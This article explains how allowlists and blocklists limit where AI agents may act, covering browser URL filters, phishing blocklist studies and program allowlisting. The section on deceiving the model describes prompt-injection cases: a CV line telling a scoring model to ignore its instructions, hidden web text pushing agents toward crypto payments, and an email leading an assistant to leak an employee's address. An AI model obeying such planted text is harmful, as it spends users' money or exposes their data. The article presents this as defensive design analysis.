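# Allowlists and blocklists as limits on where AI agents may act

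## What an allowlist and a blocklist do

A system with an allowlist permits only what is on the list. A system with a blocklist permits everything except what is on the list. Whitelist and blacklist are older names for the two, and some writers call a blocklist a denylist. For decades companies, network operators and parents have used them to control which websites people open, which programs run on a computer and whose email arrives. Developers of AI systems that browse the web now use them too.

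An allowlist and a blocklist differ in their default, the rule for anything the list does not mention. An allowlist blocks unlisted items (default-deny, as engineers call it), while a blocklist allows them (default-permit). Barnes, Cooper and colleagues (2016) define the two models this way in *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering*, an Internet Architecture Board document, and add that the purpose of the blocking often determines the choice. A network that offers only a handful of services needs an allowlist, while someone who objects to a few sites will usually want a blocklist. Both approaches are much older than computers. In *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2011) gives the examples of an office door, which opens only for people with a key, and a casino, which lets in everyone except the people in its black book.

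An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system that generates text from the text it receives, to work through a task for a user by taking actions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model usually breaks the task into steps and carries them out through tools, which are functions that fetch something (run a search, read a file) or change something (send an email, execute a command). Programmers fix most of the steps of ordinary software in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, partly in response to what it has just read, so nobody can tell from its code which sites it will visit. An allowlist or blocklist limits that behaviour from outside the agent, and how strictly it does so depends on how the list works.

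### Four components

An allowlist or blocklist has entries, a rule that matches requests to entries, an enforcement point that can stop a request, and a process for updating the entries. A flaw in any of the last three can make well-chosen entries ineffective, though people arguing about allowlists tend to focus on the entries.

Chromium's *URL Blocklist filter format*, the specification that Chrome administrators follow, requires each entry to name a host, such as example.com. An entry may also name a scheme (http or https), a port, a path within the site and a query (the parameters after a question mark). An entry for example.com also covers every subdomain, such as mail.example.com, unless a dot in front of the name restricts it to that exact host.

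The matching rule determines what happens when several entries match a page, or none does. Chrome takes the entries with the longest matching host, discards those with the wrong scheme or port, and prefers the longest matching path and then the longest set of query parameters. If no entries remain, it strips the leftmost part of the host name and tries again. If a blocking entry and an allowing entry tie, the allowing entry takes precedence. If no entry matches, Chrome opens the page.

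Chrome's system is a blocklist by default. An administrator can turn it into an allowlist by adding a single entry, an asterisk, to the blocklist. The asterisk matches every host and the browser checks it last, so every page is blocked except the ones the administrator lists as exceptions. Microsoft's *Define a list of allowed URLs* describes the same method for Edge, with a limit of 1,000 exceptions.

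Barnes and colleagues distinguish three places where a list can be enforced: the endpoints (the user's machine and the website's server), the network between them, and the lookup service that turns a name like example.com into a numeric address. For an agent, these correspond to the browser it drives, a proxy that carries all its traffic, and the name server it queries. Different information is available at each. The browser has the full address of the page. A filter in the network generally does not, because HTTPS encrypts web traffic, including the page's address. The filter must then use the numeric address and port, or decrypt the traffic with a certificate that the user's machine trusts.

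Barnes and colleagues report that blocklists need continual updating, because someone has to add new unwanted addresses and delete old ones whose offending content has gone. Deletion can be harder. If the maintainers blocked a server because an attacker had taken it over, they may have no clear sign that its owner has since repaired it. An allowlist needs updating because the people or agents it restricts keep needing access to new things.

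### One request through both lists

Suppose a user tells an agent to order a bow tie, and the agent finds a shop at bowties.example. The agent's browser follows Chrome's rules.

With a blocklist, the administrator has entered a few hundred known fraud sites. When the agent requests the product page, the browser looks for entries that match bowties.example, then for entries that match the bare ending "example", then for the asterisk. It finds none, so it opens the page and the agent orders the tie. If the agent had landed instead on a counterfeit shop that a fraudster registered that morning, the browser would also have found no match and opened the page.

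Under an allowlist, the administrator enters an asterisk, which blocks every site, and two exceptions, the company's mail and an encyclopedia. The browser now refuses to open bowties.example because only the asterisk matches it. The administrator adds the shop as an exception, the agent tries again, and the page opens because the shop's entry is more specific than the asterisk. At the checkout, the shop sends the browser to a payment company at a different domain, which the browser also refuses to open until the administrator adds it. The browser would have refused to open the counterfeit shop too.

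### Counting the errors

Let H be the set of harmful requests an agent might make and G the set of legitimate ones. Let B be the requests that a blocklist covers and A the requests that an allowlist covers. Each list then makes two kinds of error:

- The blocklist lets through H \ B, the harmful requests that are not on it, and wrongly stops G ∩ B, the legitimate requests that are.
- The allowlist lets through H ∩ A, the harmful requests that it covers, and wrongly stops G \ A, the legitimate requests that it leaves out.

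In a hypothetical example, an agent tries to make 1,000 different requests in a week, 960 legitimate and 40 harmful. The blocklist blocks 30 of the harmful requests and, by mistake, 6 legitimate ones. The allowlist permits 900 legitimate requests and, by mistake or because its entries are imprecise, 2 harmful ones. The next week, the agent tries the same requests plus 50 that neither list's keeper has seen before, 30 legitimate and 20 harmful. Neither list has been updated.

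| Invented example | Harmful requests let through | Legitimate requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist, first week | 10 | 6 |
| Allowlist, first week | 2 | 60 |
| Blocklist, second week | 30 | 6 |
| Allowlist, second week | 2 | 90 |

The blocklist accounts for all the new harm, and the allowlist for all the new inconvenience. Which list is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. If letting through one harmful request is c times as bad as stopping one legitimate request, the allowlist is better in the first week when c is above 6.75 (that is, when 10c + 6 exceeds 2c + 60) and in the second week when c is above 3. For an agent that can spend money or send private files, c could easily be in the hundreds. For one that only looks up train times, it might be below 1.

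An allowlist of everything outside B would make the same decisions as the blocklist, but nobody can write that list down, and the sets change over time. Attackers read blocklists, or at least notice when their traffic stops. Barnes and colleagues describe content that moves to another domain, and "snowshoe" spammers who spread their sending across many networks so that any single block has little effect. These moves enlarge H \ B, which researchers have measured for real web blocklists. An attacker facing an allowlist gains nothing from a new domain and has to find something harmful to do inside A.

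### What a single entry can separate

How much harm an agent can do within A depends largely on granularity, which is how finely entries can distinguish between requests. An entry that allows all of bowties.example lets the agent look at ties and order one. It also lets the agent order four hundred, change the delivery address to a stranger's, and paste the user's home address into a public product review. All of these requests go to the same domain, so the entry can only allow or block them together.

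Coarse blocklist entries block too much. A filter that blocks an IP address stops access to every site at that address, including sites unrelated to the target.

More specific entries help up to a point. In an example from Chromium, an administrator blocks YouTube but permits two videos by their identifiers. An address can repeat a parameter, so someone could put a permitted video and a forbidden one in the same address. Chromium blocks such an address, because a blocking entry takes effect if any of the values matches, while an allowing entry takes effect only if all of them do.

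Fine-grained entries take more work to write and maintain because there are more of them, and only an enforcement point that sees the full address can apply them. Even then, they can't distinguish between requests sent to the same address. A web form typically sends its contents in the body of the request, so an order for one tie and an order for four hundred can go to an identical address. Telling them apart requires a rule about the action, such as a limit on quantity or price.

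### The case for refusing by default

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for secure systems. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is a default-deny rule under which a system should refuse access unless specified conditions grant it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They reasoned in part that the designers of any large system will give some objects too little thought, and that refusing access to those objects is safer.

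The better part, I think most readers will find, concerns what happens after a mistake.

When a designer forgets to grant a permission (an error in G \ A), somebody who cannot do their work soon complains. A forgotten prohibition (an error in H \ B) may go unnoticed, because ordinary users have no reason to try the action it should have blocked.

In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Marcus Ranum (2005), who designed early firewalls, ranked "Default Permit" first and "Enumerating Badness", the habit of listing every known threat, second. Listing threats made sense, he wrote, when there were about 15 well-known ways to break into a network. By 2005 a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while his own computer held about 30 legitimate programs, and he thought it absurd to track the viruses when he could track the programs. He also described an online bank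 that had planned to divert known attacks away from its website. He persuaded it to divert every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses instead, and he reports that the site held up well. This is one anecdote from the man who gave the advice, but it shows that an allowlist suits a case like the bank's, where the operator knows every address on its own site.

Ranum's ratio of 2,500 to 1 compares the whole world's viruses with one man's programs, so it is less decisive than it looks. Kurt Wismer, a commenter under Schneier's essay, objected to a similar comparison there and wrote that, counted the same way, legitimate program files outnumber malicious ones by orders of magnitude. Silicon UK's *Whitelisting is good for ATMs, not so good for humans* reports a similar point from Carey Nachenberg of Symantec, an antivirus company with an obvious interest in the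 matter. He said that users install millions of legitimate applications a day from hundreds of thousands of vendors, and that an average company has almost no hope of keeping a complete and current list of them. Ranum's arithmetic therefore works for a machine with a small, known job, but much less well for a person or an agent whose next task could be anything.

Ranum had heard a version of this objection from executives, who told him that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every program in use. He answered that a technology chief who doesn't know what the technology is doing can't plan capacity or security either. That is a fair reply about a company's own machines, but it does little to help a user who wants a bow tie from a shop that nobody at the company has heard of. Under default-deny, ignorance hampers legitimate use instead of security, because legitimate requests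 are refused unless someone spends hours working on the list. Schneier adds that default-deny limits liberty, since whoever keeps the list decides what everyone else may run. His example is the iPhone, whose programs need Apple's approval.

Refusing access can also be unsafe. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave in an emergency. A door that refused everyone would be a hazard. In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci doubts on similar grounds that "deny access" is a sufficient rule once computers run cars and planes. The stakes are lower for an agent's errands, but if a list stops the agent after it pays for a tie and before it fills in the delivery form, the user is charged for a tie that won't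 be delivered.

### When someone deceives the model

These old arguments are more urgent for agents because outsiders can redirect an agent with plain text. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. This can happen because a language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the recruiter's words and the candidate's. A database, by contrast, can keep commands and data strictly apart.

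Attackers already try this on real websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Later the same month, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four research teams that had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

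The obvious defence against prompt injection is a filter for suspicious phrases. Such a filter is a blocklist, and it has a blocklist's weakness in an extreme form because, as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Some attacks contain nothing that looks suspicious. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, but partway down it says that the reader's assistant is authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing against ChatGPT, the attack worked half the time.

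OpenAI says its models' training defeats most of the attacks it sees, but it also recommends designing for the ones that succeed. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and some of the lies will work, so the company's payment software caps refunds. The cap applies even when the worker believes a lie, because it doesn't depend on what the customer says.

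A list enforced outside the model works the same way. The proxy or browser compares the requested address with the entries and does not consider the reasons for the request. Even if the model fully follows an injected instruction, it can only issue a request, which goes through the same check as any other. A list inside the prompt ("visit only these sites") does not offer this assurance, because the attacker's text can contradict it. The external list protects only if every route out of the agent's environment passes through the check and the agent cannot edit the entries.

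Even then, the proxy can check only what the entries distinguish. If the agent follows a planted instruction to send the user's address to an unlisted server, the proxy blocks the request, but if the instruction is to post the address as a review at bowties.example, the request belongs to H ∩ A and goes through. If the shop publishes its customers' reviews, the instruction may have come from one of them.

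## How web blocklists find harmful sites and what they miss

Most people who browse the web use a blocklist. Chrome, Safari and Firefox check pages against Google Safe Browsing, Google's list of harmful sites, and show a full-page warning when a page matches. Microsoft's Edge does the same with a list called SmartScreen. Safe Browsing covers malware and several kinds of fraud, but researchers have mostly tested it on phishing sites, which imitate a trusted site such as a bank to collect passwords and card numbers. Few blocklists have more resources. Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* reports that Safe Browsing checks more than 10 billion addresses and files a day, leading to more than 3 million warnings. The sites it misses therefore give a fair idea of how many harmful requests even a good blocklist lets through.

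### From a new site to a warning

People keep visiting a phishing site until their browser blocks it, which can happen only after someone notices the site, Google decides that it is harmful, and the browser receives that decision.

*PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual ways blocklist operators learn of sites: reports from the public, monitoring of spam email and web traffic, and tips from the companies that phishers imitate. Many reports pass through the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that pools phishing addresses. Chrome is also a source. In *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024) studied three years of its open-source code and found that the browser downloads two small machine-learning models. One scores a page's address, wording and structure, and the other scores its appearance. If either score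 is high enough, Chrome warns the user and sends the address to Google's servers, which separately determine whether to list it.

A crawler, which is a program that visits web pages automatically, checks a suspect address by loading the page. Many phishing sites try to detect crawlers and show them a harmless page, which is known as cloaking. Google can't block a site on the strength of a report alone, because a false entry would block a legitimate business in most of the world's browsers.

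A new entry then has to reach those browsers. Chrome used to check pages against a copy of the list on the user's device, and it updated that copy every 30 to 60 minutes (Google, 2024).

Most of the damage from a phishing site happens before the site is listed. Phishing pages often load images or scripts from the servers of the company they imitate, so the company can see the visits in its own records. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) analysed a year of such records from a large financial company, covering 404,628 phishing addresses. On average, the first victim arrived nearly nine hours before the address appeared in a feed of known phishing sites. Of the people whose accounts attackers later abused, 62.73% had visited before the address appeared there.

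Browser warnings took effect gradually after detection. One hour later, attacks were about 72% as effective as before, and after two hours about 44%. The figure took seven hours to settle below 10%. The nine hours before anyone recognises the site matter far more than an hour's delay in updating a browser's copy of the list.

### Tests on planted and real phishing sites

*An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (Steve Sheng and colleagues, 2009) tested eight anti-phishing toolbars on 191 phishing sites less than half an hour old. Most of the blocklists caught fewer than 20% of the sites at first. Twelve hours later they caught between 47% and 83%, but 63% of the phishing campaigns had lasted less than two hours. The toolbars flagged none of the 13,458 legitimate addresses tested.

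Later researchers built their own phishing sites so that they could control when each site appeared and who was told about it. For the 2019 paper *PhishFarm*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues put up 2,380 harmless imitations of PayPal's site, with PayPal's permission, and reported them to ten anti-phishing organisations. Most of the sites used simple cloaking, such as showing the page only to visitors on certain devices or in certain countries. On average, cloaking made a site more than 55% less likely to be blocklisted. The researchers also found that blocklists didn't work properly in the mobile versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox. The companies involved partly fixed the problem after hearing of it.

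*PhishTime* repeated the exercise over nine months, with 2,862 new sites in six rounds. Oest and colleagues gave the sites meaningless names, registered most of the domains six months ahead so that they would not look new, and checked six desktop browsers at least every ten minutes for a week. Among sites that used no evasion techniques, Safe Browsing listed 92.9%, typically within an hour. SmartScreen listed 93.2% but took nearly three hours, and the Opera browser's list included only 60.5%.

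Those averages include the third round, in September 2019, when Safe Browsing's coverage fell to 64.8%. It was at least 98% in each of the other five rounds. The researchers traced much of the drop to a fault in PayPal's own system for crawling reported sites. The fault, which PayPal then repaired, had weakened the protection in browsers made by other companies.

When phishing sites sent visitors through a redirecting link, the final page took almost three hours to appear on blocklists, and coverage fell to between 84% and 89%. Safe Browsing missed every site that waited for some human action before showing the fake login page. The researchers had copied this technique from real phishing sites, where it was still rare. Of 4,393 real PayPal phishing addresses they examined, 183 were still not blocked by browsers two hours after the researchers reported them, and 96 of those went offline without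 ever appearing on a list.

The largest study, *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), followed only real sites. It took 286,237 phishing addresses from the APWG's feed over five months and revisited each one every half hour until the site failed to respond three times in a row. Half of the sites were gone within 5.46 hours, but a few lasted for weeks and raised the average to 54 hours. Safe Browsing listed 18.4% of the addresses. The median delay before listing was 5.80 hours, and a minority of very slow cases raised the average to 108.73 hours.

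Lee and colleagues add that 83.93% of the listings came after the site had gone offline. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, since the sites that Safe Browsing listed stayed online for a median of 7.86 hours, longer than the median delay in listing them. Elsewhere in the paper, the same percentage seems to describe sites that disappeared before the *average* delay had passed, which is a much weaker finding. The share of listings that came too late is probably below 84%, though still large.

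### Why the results range from almost nothing to 98%

Blocklists are much more likely to catch a phishing site if someone reports it. In May 2020 Pourmohamad and colleagues set up 14 groups of 35 harmless phishing sites and visited all of them in Chrome, but reported only nine of the groups to Google. Within a week, desktop Chrome was blocking 310 of the 315 reported sites and one of the 175 unreported ones. Chrome's built-in models contributed almost nothing. By April 2023 the models had improved, and Google listed 57 of 105 unreported sites that had an ordinary login page and no cloaking, but only four of 70 cloaked sites and none of 70 that didn't show a login form immediately.

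Whether a site gets listed also depends on who receives the report and what it contains. In the *PhishTime* tests, Safe Browsing listed 98.1% of the sites reported only to the APWG and 16.2% of those reported only to PayPal, partly because PayPal's crawler was broken. For cloaked sites, reports that gave only the address led to a listing in 20.4% of cases, compared with 90.7% for reports that included a screenshot, the page's source code and other evidence.

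These results make the 18.4% in *7 Days Later* look odd, because every address in that study came from the APWG. Lee and colleagues suggest that Google has no access to the APWG's data, but in 2019 reports to the APWG evidently reached Google somehow. Data sharing may have changed since. A simpler explanation for much of the gap may be that planted sites stay online for the whole week of the test and real ones don't. The real sites that Safe Browsing missed had a median life of only 2.67 hours, so a crawler checking a morning report in the afternoon would often have found nothing. *7 Days Later* also used the downloadable version of Google's list, which may lack entries that Chrome can now look up on Google's servers.

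Blocklist coverage also depends on the kind of harm. *Anansi* (2026) describes a system for finding fake job offers sent by text message and similar channels. The system found 135 scam websites, of which Safe Browsing listed 15.6%. These sites contain no malicious code and look like ordinary recruitment pages. *ReDence* (2026), which covers 17 kinds of scam, reports that Safe Browsing recognised 44.1% of the sites that tried to steal login details but only 7.9% of the others. Safe Browsing's overall coverage of these scams rose from 16.3% to 33.0% in the week after the researchers reported them.

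| Sites | Who reported them | Share that Safe Browsing listed | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, no evasion, 2019 | Researchers, through several channels | 92.9% | Oest and colleagues, *PhishTime* |
| Planted, 2019 | Researchers, to the APWG only | 98.1% | Oest and colleagues, *PhishTime* |
| Planted, 2019 | Researchers, to PayPal only | 16.2% | Oest and colleagues, *PhishTime* |
| Planted, 2020 | Researchers, to Google | 98.4% | Pourmohamad and colleagues |
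| Planted, 2020 | Nobody | 0.6% | Pourmohamad and colleagues |
| Real phishing addresses | Various, through the APWG | 18.4% | Lee and colleagues |
| Real scams, a week after reporting | Researchers | 33.0% | *ReDence* |

Pages that attack AI agents are likely to fall at the bottom of this range. A page with a planted instruction for an agent needs no fake login form or malicious code, so it lacks the features that Chrome's models and Google's crawlers detect. User reports will also be scarce, because a person who lands on a fake bank page may notice and report it, but someone whose agent read the page for them never saw it. No study here has measured this directly.

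### How many visits a blocklist can prevent

A site's presence on a list protects only the people who arrive afterwards. Suppose that a share c of harmful sites ever gets onto the list, and that a share s of the visits to those sites comes after the listing. If every site attracts about the same number of visits, the list can prevent at most

c × s

of all harmful visits. It will prevent fewer than that if some people click past the warning or use a browser with an old copy of the list.

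The studies give values for c, but none measures s exactly. *Sunrise to Sunset* comes closest, reporting that roughly 37% of victims arrived after detection. Using s = 0.37 is an assumption that could be wrong in either direction. The study counts a site as detected when its address enters a phishing feed, which can be hours before browsers block it, so 0.37 may be too high. However, the company's records include only people whose browsers loaded the page, and leaving out everyone who turned back at a warning makes 0.37 too low.

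If s is 0.37, as assumed, the 18.4% coverage in *7 Days Later* would prevent about 7% of visits (0.184 × 0.37), and the 92.9% coverage in *PhishTime* would prevent about 34%. Even a list that eventually included every phishing site would prevent no more than 37% of visits, because the rest would happen before the sites were listed. To prevent half of all visits at 92.9% coverage, the list's operator would have to add sites early enough to raise s to 0.54.

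Sites do not attract equal numbers of visits. *Sunrise to Sunset*, by Oest and colleagues, found that the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89.13% of victims. A list with 18.4% of sites could include all of those large attacks or none of them. If s were still 0.37, a list with all of them could prevent at least 33% of visits, and a list with none could prevent at most 4%. So c should be the share of *visits* that go to sites on the list, and a raw count of sites is a poor guide to that share. The larger attacks in the study were also good at evading detection, and some stayed online for months, so the lower figure is hard to dismiss.

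For an agent, s may be smaller still. An attacker who emails the same link to a million people has to keep the site up long enough for them to read their email, but one targeting a single company's agent could use a new address for just one visit. No visits would then come after the listing, so s would be zero.

### Adding more lists

When one blocklist misses most harmful sites, adding others helps less than one might hope. Lee and colleagues compared their phishing addresses with seven blocklists besides Safe Browsing. The best of them, OpenPhish, contained 5.8% of the addresses. All seven together could have covered at most 8.8%, even if no address appeared on more than one list.

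Blocklists also differ in what they cover. In *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared two expensive commercial feeds of threat data, including addresses that attackers use. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, yet the feeds' data on those groups overlapped by an average of 2.5% to 4.0%. Lists differ partly because their keepers have different sources. The three free lists of dangerous domains in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) come from a security company, a community project and a university in Toulouse.

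Low overlap means that a second list adds entries. It also suggests that many harmful sites are on neither list, since two nearly complete lists of the same threats would resemble each other. Each extra list also brings its own mistakes and stale entries. Bell, Paterson and Cavallaro (2019), in *Catch Me (On Time) If You Can*, compared the links in more than 182 million tweets with three blocklists. Safe Browsing caught many harmful links within six hours but missed many others for at least 20 days. A similarly large number of links stayed on the list for at least 150 days, and the researchers suspected that some of those were no longer harmful or never had been.

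### Filters that block by subject

Phishing lists rarely block legitimate pages. Filtering out pornography for children is harder, because the filters must sort pages by subject, and the boundaries between subjects are vague. In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (2002), Caroline Richardson and colleagues measured how often filters blocked health pages and how often they missed pornography. They ran searches a teenager might make and sorted the results by hand into 2,467 health pages, 516 pornographic pages and others. They then tested six filters common in schools and libraries, and one for home computers, on these pages.

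| Filter setting | Health pages wrongly blocked | Pornographic pages wrongly let through |
|---|---|---|
| Least strict | 1.4% | 13% |
| Moderate | 5% | 10% |
| Most strict | 24% | 9% |

The strictest setting blocked 1 more of every 100 pornographic pages than the moderate setting did, and 19 more of every 100 health pages. Even at the least strict setting, the filters blocked about 10% of the health pages that came up in searches on some sexual topics, such as condoms, compared with an average of 1.4% for all health pages.

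The web has changed a great deal since the study, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to a modern filter, but the trade-off probably still holds. A company that tries to keep its agent away from whole subjects, such as gambling or medical advice, will face the same choice of settings, and the strictest may block many useful pages for very little extra safety.

### The case for blocklists

Blocklists are worth having despite the sites they miss, because they require almost no effort from users. Nobody has to approve a shop before an agent can buy from it, whereas an allowlist that blocked every phishing site would also block most of the web. False alarms are also rare enough that people leave blocklists switched on.

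Blocklists protect users well once a site is listed. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, warnings alone cut the effectiveness of phishing sites to under 10%, and they reached everyone with a suitable browser, including people who had never heard of phishing. Blocklists also work faster than the main alternative, asking a hosting company to remove the site. Oest and colleagues found in *PhishTime* that one large takedown service took a median of 23.6 hours. Safe Browsing usually took about one hour.

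Browsers have become quicker at blocking harmful sites since most of these studies. In March 2024 Google made real-time checking the default in Chrome, saying that most unsafe sites now exist for less than ten minutes. (*7 Days Later* found that sites lasted much longer, but its sample could not include sites that vanished before anyone reported them.) Chrome first checks the address against recent results stored on the device. If it finds nothing, it sends part of a hash, a short code computed from the address, to Google's servers through another company, Fastly. Fastly can see who is asking but can't read the code, which it passes to Google without identifying the user. If the servers respond too slowly or not at all, Chrome temporarily goes back to using the copy of the blocklist on the device.

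Real-time checking removes the 30 to 60 minutes that a new entry used to take to reach the browser. Google acknowledges that it does not shorten the time needed to confirm that a site is harmful. To cover that period, Chrome has an optional mode, Enhanced Protection, which sends Google more data and uses machine learning to judge sites that are not yet on any list. Google's *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* says that more than a billion people use the mode and estimates that it makes them twice as safe from phishing and other scams as the standard mode. If that is right, switching it on in an agent's browser is worth the minute it takes, although doubling protection that starts below 20% for many kinds of scam still leaves large gaps.

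## Program allowlists on computers: operation, upkeep and weak points

Marcus Ranum advised listing legitimate programs instead of viruses. An operating system can follow this advice by refusing to start any program that is not on the list. Security staff call this application control or application whitelisting, and companies and governments have long used it. Anyone writing an allowlist for an agent can learn from their experience how much work such a list takes and what attackers do when they can't run their own programs.

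### How a computer decides whether a program may run

When a user opens a program, or one program starts another, the operating system holds the launch while it examines the file and looks for a matching allowlist entry. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST SP 800-167), describes what a computer can do with a file that no entry covers. The computer can block the file, ask the user or an administrator, or run it unless it is on a blocklist. Most products also have an audit mode, in which the computer runs everything and keeps a record.

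Santa, a free program for Macs that Google staff developed, keeps its rules in a database on the Mac and downloads new ones from a server. If the server is unreachable, each Mac continues to enforce the last rules it received, according to North Pole Security, the company that now maintains Santa.

*Implementing application control* (2011), guidance from the Australian government's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, defines application control narrowly. It excludes company portals that offer approved programs, since people can still run programs from elsewhere. The current version also excludes web filters that stop downloads and cloud services that look up a program's reputation before it runs. Sedgewick and colleagues, however, list reputation services as an option for handling new files. These services save work, but what runs then depends on an outside company's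 database.

An allowlist doesn't control what a program does after it starts. Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker* gives this warning about AppLocker, one of the two allowlisting systems in Windows. Sedgewick and colleagues add that most products check files in storage but don't ensure that the copy in memory stays unchanged.

Scripts are harder to control. A script is a text file of instructions that another program, an interpreter, reads and carries out. The operating system checks whether the interpreter is on the list and, if it is, lets it run, whatever the script contains. Some products can check individual scripts, while others can only permit or block a whole scripting language. *Track naughty and nice binaries with Google Santa* (Verhoef, 2018) and Praetorian's *Implementing Application Whitelisting with Google Santa and Upvote (Part 1 of 2)* both note that Santa does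 not check scripts. This is a serious gap when an AI agent can write code. If the computer permits Python, a common interpreter, the agent can write and run any Python program, and the program allowlist will register only one approved launch. Developers of coding agents therefore also use lists of permitted commands.

### What an entry can identify

An allowlist entry has to describe a program in a way the computer can check, and the descriptions that are easiest to maintain are usually also the easiest to fake.

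An entry for a file path permits everything in the folder where the program sits, so it is only as secure as that folder. File names are less secure, because an attacker can give a malicious file any name. An attacker can also pad a file to a chosen size.

An entry can instead hold a cryptographic hash of the file's contents. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, so this type of entry permits only one exact version of a file, whatever its name or location. An entry can also rely on a digital signature. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and the computer uses a matching certificate to confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The entry can then permit everything from that publisher, including future programs.

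| What the entry checks | What it stops | What can still get through | When it needs updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | Programs in other folders, such as downloads | Any file that someone manages to put in the folder | Rarely |
| File name | Files with unlisted names | Malware with a permitted name | Rarely |
| File size | Files of a different length | Malware padded to the right length | When a new version changes the length |
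| Publisher's signature | Unsigned files and other publishers' files | Old versions with known flaws, and anything else the publisher signs | When there is a new publisher or a new key |
| Cryptographic hash | Every file except the listed version | Attacks on flaws in the listed version | At every new version |

Sedgewick and colleagues recommend combining signatures with hashes for accuracy, but concede that the upkeep can be a significant burden. Administrators have to remove old hashes as well as add new ones, or the computer will keep permitting a version with a known flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts hashes, suitably protected paths, and publisher rules that name both the publisher and the product, but rejects file names.

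*Santa Past, Present, And Future*, a 2024 talk by Markowsky and White, two former leaders of the Santa project at Google, follows an imaginary software package through three versions. The hashes change with new versions, and the third version also has a new certificate. An entry for the Team ID, the identifier that Apple gives each developer, covers all three versions. Santa applies the most specific matching rule first, so an administrator can allow all of a developer's software but block one product, such as a cloud storage program.

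Path entries need care too. The Australian Signals Directorate's basic rules for AppLocker permit everything in the Windows folder except subfolders, such as those for temporary files and scheduled tasks, where malware could otherwise save a file and run it. Microsoft's *Introducing Windows Defender Application Control*, about AppLocker's successor, describes a more general fix in which Windows checks, each time a program starts from a permitted folder, that only administrators can write to that location.

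### From inventory to enforcement

Many security staff like the idea of application control but are less keen to introduce it. RVAsec's *OS X App Whitelisting Without Losing Your Job*, a notice for a talk by Chris Czub of the security company Duo, describes application control as easy to recommend but hard to deploy widely without friction.

Setting up an allowlist starts with an inventory of the programs to allow. Sedgewick and colleagues describe building it from a vendor's data on known good programs or by scanning a freshly installed, unused computer. Scanning a computer already in use is quicker but riskier, because any malware on it would be added to the allowlist.

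The administrator then turns on audit mode and looks at what the list would have blocked. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend watching what happens when software updates arrive. If staff have to switch the product off to install a security update, it may be the wrong product. King, Janosko and colleagues (2018), who describe in *BeyondCorp* how Google protects its employees' computers, also begin in monitoring mode and choose test groups likely to have problems. They might have hardware engineers test a tool that audits USB devices, because those engineers plug in unusual equipment. Praetorian, a security firm, studied how its own staff worked before introducing Santa, so that they would need fewer approvals. Even a month of careful monitoring can miss a program that the accounts department opens once a year.

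Enforcement also starts on a few machines, so that a mistake in the list stops only a few people from working. Because some users will try to turn the control off, many products are designed to be hidden from them. Newer versions of Windows can also use virtualisation to isolate the checking software from the rest of the system, which protects the control even from an attacker with administrator rights.

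Updates would soon make an allowlist useless if staff had to approve each one by hand. Most products therefore let an administrator name trusted updaters, such as the company's patching service, whose files go onto the list automatically.

Some users will still need exceptions. King and colleagues want each exception to be measurable and to have a time limit. If people keep renewing one, they say, the control isn't working and needs a redesign. Windows offers home users a stricter control, Smart App Control, which blocks untrusted apps. According to Microsoft's *Smart App Control Frequently Asked Questions*, users cannot make an exception for a single app, though they can turn the whole feature off. A user who badly needs one blocked program may well do that and lose protection against all the others.

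### How many requests a thousand computers produce

Google has published accounts of how its staff approve programs, but they are little help in estimating the number of requests, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and on each one somebody tries to run an unlisted program once every 20 working days. That makes 50 requests a day. If an administrator needs six minutes to look into each, reviewing them takes five hours of staff time a day.

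| Invented example, 1,000 computers | Requests a day | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve each program separately for each computer | 50 | 5 hours |
| Publisher entries also cover 60% of the requests | 20 | 2 hours |
| Each approval also applies to every computer, and half the remaining requests are repeats | 10 | 1 hour |

The people waiting for approval may lose more time than the administrators spend on it. If each of the 50 is stuck for two hours, the company loses 100 hours of work a day, compared with five hours of administrators' time. If approval takes ten minutes, it loses about eight hours.

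Updates can cause more trouble than new programs. Suppose the company uses 400 programs and each gets a new version every 20 working days. A list of hashes then needs, on average, at least 20 new entries every working day. If the administrator forgets to add a new version of the web browser, it won't open for up to 1,000 people in the morning, which is as many blocked launches as the company normally has in 20 days. A trusted updater or a publisher entry would avoid the problem.

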